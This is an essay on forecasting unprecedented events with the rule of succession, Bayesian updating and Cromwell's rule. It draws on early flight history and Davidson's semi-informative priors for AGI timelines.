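| Cayley's design, 1799 | 104 | 8.7% |
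| Lilienthal's glides, 1891 | 12 | 43% |

The same formula gives answers that differ by a factor of 100 because the only evidence it uses is the number of failures. It counts a year in which nobody had an engine as heavily against flight as a year in which several people were flying gliders. When the record is much longer than the period ahead, the chance of a success in that period is roughly its length divided by the length of the record, so a record 22 times as long makes the chance about 22 times smaller.

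The count should start when success first became possible, or at least when people could first learn something from a failure. For flight this was probably around 1890. Chanute published his figures on engine weights in 1894, so a forecaster in 1903 could have chosen a late starting date without hindsight. But she would have needed to know about engines, and the count was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

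Effort is often a better unit than time. Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in five years, probably more than everyone before him combined. Suppose the total effort ever spent on flight was doubling every ten years. The next decade would then contain as many trials as all of history before it, and the rule of succession would give a chance of about 50%, whether the forecaster measured effort in glides, hours or money. Counting calendar years since Cayley gives 8.7% for the same decade. But effort is harder to measure, and a thousand people jumping off towers with the same useless wings don't amount to a thousand separate trials.

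### The sceptic's best model

A sceptic can object that Laplace assumed the event was possible. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, so it gives no weight to p being exactly zero. It would be fairer to put half of one's belief on "impossible" and spread the other half evenly over that range.

If the thing is impossible, 50 failures are certain. If it is possible and every p is equally likely, the chance of 50 failures is 1/51, from the integral above. The two hypotheses started out equally probable, so the odds are now 51 to 1 in favour of "impossible", which has a probability of 51/52, or 98%. The next trial succeeds only if the thing is possible (1/52) and, given that, the trial works (another 1/52), so the chance of success is 1/2,704, or about 0.04%.

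This is the best mathematical case for dismissing a prediction on its record. The chance falls with the square of the number of failures, so after 1,000 of them it is about one in a million. It never reaches zero, because a finite run of failures cannot rule out a small probability of success. A sceptic could reach zero only by being certain before the first trial that success was impossible, and then the record would not affect the conclusion.

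The model would have done badly on flight. After 104 years of failure since Cayley, it gives a chance of about 1 in 1,200 that anyone would succeed in the decade when the Wrights flew. The mistake was putting half of the prior probability on "impossible". Birds could fly, so a sceptic needed a specific reason why a machine could not, such as Newcomb's argument about size.

"Impossible" gains so much ground mainly because the alternative hypothesis uses a uniform prior, which gives the first trial an implausibly high 50% chance of success. Suppose the forecaster instead takes the alternative to be that success is possible but hard, with a 1 in 300 chance on each trial. Fifty straight failures then have a probability of about 85%, so they are only weak evidence that success is impossible. The sceptic's belief in "impossible" rises only from 50% to 54%, and the chance of success on the next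 trial is 0.15%, four times the figure under the uniform prior.

### When the trials are not alike

All these formulas assume that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others, so their order doesn't matter. That is reasonable for tosses of a bent coin but usually wrong for attempts at an invention, because inventors learn from earlier attempts.

If a key has a 50% chance of being in a cabinet with 100 drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them, the first drawer has a 0.5% chance of containing it. After 50 empty drawers, the chance that the key is in the cabinet has fallen to one third. But because only 50 drawers are left, the chance that it is in the next one has risen to 1/3 × 1/50, or 0.67%. Under the rule of succession, by contrast, 50 failures can only lower the chance of success on the next trial.

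The Wrights used the failure of their 1901 glider to design a better one, so that failure should have raised a forecaster's odds of success in 1902, not lowered them. Their attempts were more like searching drawers, where each empty drawer makes the next more likely to hold the missing item, than like tossing a coin.

Better tools break the assumption in another way. If an attempt needs a light enough engine, its chance of success is zero until such engines exist and may be substantial afterwards, so an average over the two periods is wrong for both.

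Later trials can also be less likely to succeed than earlier ones, and then the formulas give probabilities that are too high. People may try the most promising ideas first, or the able researchers may move to another subject. The formulas also assume that each trial adds new evidence. Fifty prophets who calculate the end of the world from the same few verses are closer to one trial than to fifty. But if a forecaster counts them as one trial, the rule of succession gives the next prophet a 1/3 chance of being right, which is far too high. This happens because the result for a short record depends mostly on the 50% chance that Laplace gave to the first trial.

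### Davidson's forecast for AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to repair these faults and apply the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson was then working for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AGI might arrive.

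Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year she hears how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability she should have given in 2021 to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

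With 64 failed years and 16 still to come, the rule of succession puts the chance of AGI in those 16 years at 16/81, or 20%. But at Dartmouth, before any years had failed, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Davidson gives the example of a building that has been standing for a month. The rule suggests that it will probably last about another month, although we know that buildings usually last much longer.

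So Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability instead of fixing it at one half. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). The larger v is, the less a given run of failures lowers the chance. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. The rule of succession sets N to 2 and v to 1, and Jeffreys' prior sets N to 2 and v to ½. Davidson mostly sets v to 1.

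To choose N, he looked at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
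| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The cautious figure of 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance that a serious field achieves such an aim within a century. Davidson listed 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures the list omits. The data on the conjectures are the best, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

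If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, its chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%. The failures contribute very little to this low figure, since 64 of them reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance well below 5% must be relying on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, because past failures alone cannot justify such a low number.

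### Researchers and computing power as trials

Davidson also replaced calendar years with two measures of effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years people have spent on AI research. He chose the first-trial probability so that the forecast would stay at 4% if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. Judging by the number of published papers, it had grown at about 11%, so each year contained more trials, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8%. In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing was getting cheaper while companies were spending more on it, and this version gave 15%.

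Changing the start date matters less here than it did for flight. People have arguably been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, but technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as about 220 trials, and the chance by 2036 was 2.7% instead of 4%. If every year counted equally, the chance would be 0.2%.

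He then averaged the versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was about 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%, according to the summary *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

### Objections to the forecast

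One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach "useless". The commenter denied that there is any clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, or that the chance of success on it would tell us anything about later trials.

Davidson agrees that AI research is not a series of identical trials, but he replies that a more realistic model gives similar answers. He tried one in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The chance of success in the early years is much lower, as it should be, but after a few decades the models give roughly the same probabilities.

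They agree only because the person in isolation doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose she learned that exactly three were missing, that they were independent, and that people had worked on each since 1956 without success. Even with Laplace's generous 20% for each, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Knowing a little about the remaining work can thus change the forecast more than any choice of formula. The defence works only for somebody who knows as little as Davidson's imaginary forecaster, and everyone who follows AI knows more than that.

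Another worry is that the method would assign a sizeable probability to any wild idea, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different, because alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone is still trying, and there are better grounds for thinking the goal impossible. This is fair, but it means the forecast depends almost entirely on the inputs. Changing the first-trial probability alone from 1/3,000 to 1/50 raises the calendar-year forecast from 0.5% to 12%, and Davidson acknowledges that he chose this probability by subjective judgement from weak evidence.

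A single percentage also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A forecaster can give heads a probability of one half both for a coin tested thousands of times and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI may reasonably care about the difference. The range from 1% to 18% shows that uncertainty better than the 8% does.

### Evidence since 2021

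Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. No AI system yet fits his definition of AGI, so that condition holds. Most of the fall comes from having fewer years left, as the calendar-year version shows. With 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the yearly chance is 1/370, close to the 1/364 of 2021. But only ten years remain instead of sixteen, so the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%.

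In the versions based on effort, more trials have taken place than he expected. He cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had already cost more than that by 2023. The extra trials have not produced AGI, which lowers the chance that each later trial will succeed. But if spending keeps growing, there will also be many more trials before 2036 than the cautious version assumed.

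The forecast leaves out the most important news by design. The person in isolation would not know that METR's time horizon has risen from half a minute to 27 hours, or that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson thought that evidence about AI's abilities should *lower* the estimate for the next few years, because systems were not close to doing things like running a company or conducting scientific research. They have since come much closer, though the models' failure in Epoch AI's 2026 test suggests that a gap remains.

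He also wrote that his method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving. METR's series is an attempt to measure both, although nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI.

A forecaster can still start from his figure of 4.6%, which is odds of about 1 to 21, and multiply those odds by how much more likely the observed progress is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it will not. If the progress is twice as likely, the chance rises to 9%, and if it is ten times as likely, to 33%. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably choose a small multiplier, and Kokotajlo a very large one. Counting the years without AGI cannot settle their disagreement about what the recent successes mean.

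## When a probability of zero or near zero is justified

The rule of succession never gives a probability of zero after a finite run of failures. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a more general reason why experience alone cannot prove that something will never happen. He argued that a person who denies a theorem of geometry contradicts himself, but a person who says that the sun will not rise tomorrow does not. Logic therefore cannot guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Experience cannot guarantee it either, because the fact that the future has always resembled the past so far is a reason to expect more of the same only if we already assume that the resemblance will continue.

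The fact that nobody has ever done something doesn't logically rule out somebody doing it tomorrow. Hume's doubt about whether the future will resemble the past applies equally to every forecast from experience, so it can't favour one over another. Even a forecast of change, such as that solar power will keep growing at its past rate, assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume did not want people to stop learning from experience, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.

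Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He gave the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", since frost was unlike anything he had experienced and he needed very strong testimony to believe in it. In a later footnote, Hume added that people in Sumatra had never seen water in a Russian winter, so they could not be sure what happened to it there. The footnote contains the better rule, which is that past experience is strong evidence only about similar conditions. The prince had watched water stay liquid on many days, but none of them was cold, so he knew almost nothing about cold water. Similarly, attempts to fly before 1890 provided evidence about flight without a light engine.

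### Why zero differs from one in a million

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating a credence on new evidence. It is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In 1905 tram passengers asked a Dayton newspaper why it printed nothing about the Wrights' flights. Suppose this report was a thousand times more likely if the brothers could fly than if they could not. An editor who had given the claim a 1% chance starts with odds of 1 to 99. The report raises them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%. An editor who started at one in a million reaches only about 0.1%. An editor who started at exactly zero stays at zero, because a thousand times zero is zero. The table adds further reports,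 each as strong as the first and independent of it.

| Credence at the start | After one story | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% | Over 99.9999% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of one in a million was much too low, but three good reports are enough to correct it, while no amount of evidence can correct an estimate of zero. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, illustrated this with the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. In a passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, he recommends giving the theory a small probability, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

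Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that, by the same theorem, anyone who starts with a probability above zero would need infinitely strong evidence to reach zero. Each failed prophecy is evidence of limited strength, so counting them can't bring the probability to zero.

People who say "zero" usually mean something weaker. The LessWrong commenter who would not have believed the Wrights until they showed him an aeroplane gave their claim a low probability rather than zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Newcomb, too, had accepted flight by 1908. The distinction matters in practice because people who treat a small probability as zero stop looking for evidence. The Dayton editors, for example, could have checked the story by taking a tram.

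Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of f receives a penalty of −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Lowering f from one in a million to zero reduces her penalty by only a millionth of a point if the event does not happen, but raises it from 13.8 to infinity if it does.

Suppose three forecasters assess the same 1,000 proposed inventions, of which exactly one arrives. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who gave each invention a 0.1% chance has a total penalty of about 7.9. The one who gave each 1% has a penalty of 14.6, because the small penalties for the 999 inventions that never arrived add up. The one who gave each zero has an infinite penalty because one did arrive. The logarithmic score suits decisions in which one mistake can be ruinous. It corresponds to the fortune of a gambler who divides all her money among the possible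 outcomes in proportion to her credences, and who loses everything if she put nothing on the outcome that occurs.

### Regularity and its critics

Lindley's advice is called Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the rule reserves probability 0 for what logic can show to be false and probability 1 for what logic can show to be true. Philosophers call a closely related principle regularity, which Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states as "If it can happen, then it has a chance of happening".

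Philosophers disagree about what counts as possible. Logic alone does not rule out that Bill Clinton is the number 17, but Hájek thinks a rational person may give that claim a probability of zero. The American philosopher David Lewis reserved zero for claims that are true in no possible world, and he meant this as a rule for a person's credences before any evidence. Later evidence can reduce a credence to zero if it contradicts the claim, but a record of failures does not contradict a success tomorrow, so it can't reduce the credence in that success to zero.

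Laplace's uniform prior favours people who believe an event is possible, because it breaks the rule against prior probabilities of zero by assigning zero to "this can never happen". The rule of succession therefore makes eventual success practically certain after any number of failures, provided that people keep trying for long enough.

Critics of regularity argue from cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. Hájek imagines a dart that lands at random on a line one unit long. Its chance of landing in a given stretch equals the stretch's length. A single point has no length, so its probability is zero, yet the dart has to land on some point. In 2007 Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, considered a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the chance that every toss comes up heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has a chance of ½, and heads on every later toss. The later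 tosses form an endless series like the original, so the chance that they are all heads is also x. Hence x = x/2, which is true only if x is zero.

Lewis wanted to give such outcomes infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This can work for the dart, but it fails for the coin if Williamson is right that the two series have the same chance, because one series would need an infinitesimal half the size of the other's. Alexander Pruss proved more generally in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* that when there are enough possibilities, they cannot all have a probability above zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

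These objections seem sound, but they do not justify giving an invention a probability of zero. Each point on the line has probability zero because infinitely many equally likely points share a total probability of 1. "Somebody will build a flying machine by 1920" has only one alternative, that nobody will, and it covers countless designs, builders and dates. It is more like a segment of the line than a point, and even a segment one millionth of the line's length has a probability of one in a million.

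In these examples too, an event with probability zero can happen. Every throw of the dart hits a point that had probability zero beforehand, so a sceptic who assigned this kind of zero to the invention would have to admit that it might appear tomorrow. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, adds that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, although some other cases of zero probability do.

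### Good reasons for a number near zero

A credence very close to zero can still be reasonable. Lindemann's proof justifies one for squaring the circle with ruler and compass, and the conservation of energy justifies one for perpetual motion. How low a probability a well-tested law justifies depends on the exact claim, though. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay. Physicists in Japan have watched a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water for most of the time since 1996, and they infer that a proton lasts more than 10³⁴ years on average, if it decays in the way theorists most expect. For that kind of decay, the chance that one particular proton decays next year is below one in 10³⁴. But physicists give a much higher probability to the claim that protons sometimes decay. Several theories predict it, and physicists are building a larger tank partly to look for it.

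A claim can also be improbable because it is specific. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that doctors will revive a cryonics patient within a hundred years, and that the first revival is equally likely to happen on any day in that period and in any of 1,000 cities. Her probability that it will happen in Lyon on 4 May 2071 is about one in 73 million, a figure calculated without any record of past failures.

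A low probability of this kind can rise very quickly. Before a lottery draw with 14 million possible combinations, each has a one in 14 million chance of winning. A reader who sees the winning combination in the next day's newspaper is right to believe the report at once, because a misprint would almost never produce exactly those numbers.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A scientist who calculates a tiny probability is assuming that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the chance that it is not. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the probability of X if A is true. Then

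P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

An argument that X is impossible shows only that X has zero probability if the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and X has a 10% chance of happening in that case, the overall probability of X is at least 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance given a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million. They admit that their own reasoning might be mistaken, but even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is should raise the report's figure about a hundredfold.

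Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. A safety argument for an American particle collider had a gap that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years.

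The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Newcomb calculated correctly from sound physics, but his model left out the extra lift from flying faster. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, also had a faulty model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

The amount that possible error adds to the probability depends on P(X|not A), the chance of the event if the argument fails. A reader in 1903 might have given Newcomb's argument a 10% chance of being wrong and thought flight 50% likely in that case, since birds fly. She would then have had to give flight a probability of at least 5%. For perpetual motion, by contrast, both numbers in the second term are minute, and so is their product. Even if physicists found that energy is not conserved in some exotic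 setting, a wheel with hinged weights would still slow down and stop.

A second, independent argument lowers the bound further. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong one time in 10,000, and the 0.1% in the earlier example falls to 0.001%.

The same correction applies to people who are almost certain that a transformation is coming. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes the transformation 99.9% likely. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and thinks the transformation 50% likely in that case, should give the transformation a probability of about 95%.

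### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by those methods how knowledge will grow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his remark that, if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who could have fully explained a uranium reactor in 1933 would already have known about fission.

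*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, replies that this premise is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now. But that does not rule out correct predictions of what people will later accept, and it does not show that there will be any new knowledge. The essay compares Popper to a teacher who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer that they don't know. The teacher has not shown that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

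The essay also mentions a second reply, which matters more for forecasting, that people can predict a discovery before they know how to make it. In the early twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Szilard knew what kind of reaction he needed five years before anyone found it in uranium. A forecaster who extends the trend in solar costs predicts the combined effect of many small discoveries without describing any of them. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists use to test their theories.

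His argument is strongest where an outcome depends on one discovery that nobody has made. It then counts equally against being sure that the discovery will never come and against naming the year it will. Rutherford had no basis for ruling out a process he had never heard of, and Bhabha could not know how many problems had to be solved before anyone could build a fusion power station.

Even careful experts can go wrong because of possibilities that nobody has thought of. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and was unknown when Kelvin made his estimates. Radioactivity was only part of the problem, though. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry questioned one of his assumptions, pointing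 out that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin had thought.

Possibilities nobody has thought of include obstacles as well as methods, and allowing for both can leave a forecast almost unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives the known ways of building some machine a 20% chance of success. Allowing a one-in-four chance of a hidden obstacle that would defeat them all reduces this to 15%. If the known ways fail, she gives a 5% chance that somebody will find a new one, which brings the total back to about 19%.

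The effects of unknown obstacles and unknown new methods cannot cancel out when the starting estimate is close to zero, because an obstacle can hardly lower it, or when it is close to certainty, because a new method can hardly raise it. Ignorance of this kind therefore supports the believer in change only against someone whose estimate is extremely low, and it supports the sceptic against someone who is nearly certain.

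### From "not zero" to "likely"

Showing that an event should not be given a probability of zero does little to show that it is likely. The reasons for not giving zero to superhuman AI apply equally to antigravity, time travel and pills that make people hibernate. The LessWrong commenter who rejected zero for the singularity thought 5% fitted the record better. That estimate may have been sensible, but justifying it required separate evidence, such as a mechanism, a partial success or an improving measurement.

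The probabilities a person assigns to many inventions must also be consistent with the number he expects to appear, because that number is the sum of the individual probabilities. Suppose a reader of science fiction lists 10,000 possible inventions and expects about 20 of them to appear this century. His probabilities must average 0.2%. If he tried to be open-minded by giving each invention 5%, he would have to expect 500. Some inventions on the list deserve far more than 0.2%, perhaps because somebody has already built a prototype, and the others must then average less.

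The same calculation can test the allowance for faulty arguments. If people gave a probability of 0.1% to each of 10,000 ideas that careful arguments had ruled out, they should expect about ten to work. If hardly any did, either the arguments were more reliable than people had assumed, or the ideas were less likely than assumed to work even when the arguments were wrong.

### When a small probability should change what people do

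Rabi replied to Fermi's estimate of ten percent that the importance of a possibility depends on its consequences. This also applies to much smaller probabilities. Ord and colleagues compare an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths with an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. The first adds 1,000 deaths on average. The second costs the owner of a $500,000 house about 50 cents on average, so almost any precaution would be a waste of money. Small chances of a benefit can matter too. If a research project has a 0.1% chance of producing an invention worth $10 billion, spending up to $10 million on it is worthwhile on average.

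The action also has to change the odds in a known direction. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. That can't be ruled out entirely, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. Many far-fetched dangers are like this. Others have a known mechanism but no reliable probability, so one person may say one in a million and another one in a trillion. Multiplying such a guess by an enormous loss gives a result no more reliable than the guess, and it is usually better to put a little effort into narrowing the range first.

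Some thinkers would ignore any probability below a fixed limit. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. Men of that age did not worry about this risk, so he thought people could treat anything less likely as zero. His rule is convenient for a single decision but unsafe for a repeated one. A daily risk of one in 20,000 is below Buffon's limit, yet it adds up to 1.8% over a year and about 60% over fifty years.

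People can most safely ignore a small probability when better evidence would reach them in time to act on it. The Paris Academy lost little by refusing to read about perpetual motion machines, because an inventor with a working machine could have run it in public. If a disaster would come without warning, people have to take precautions while its probability still looks small.
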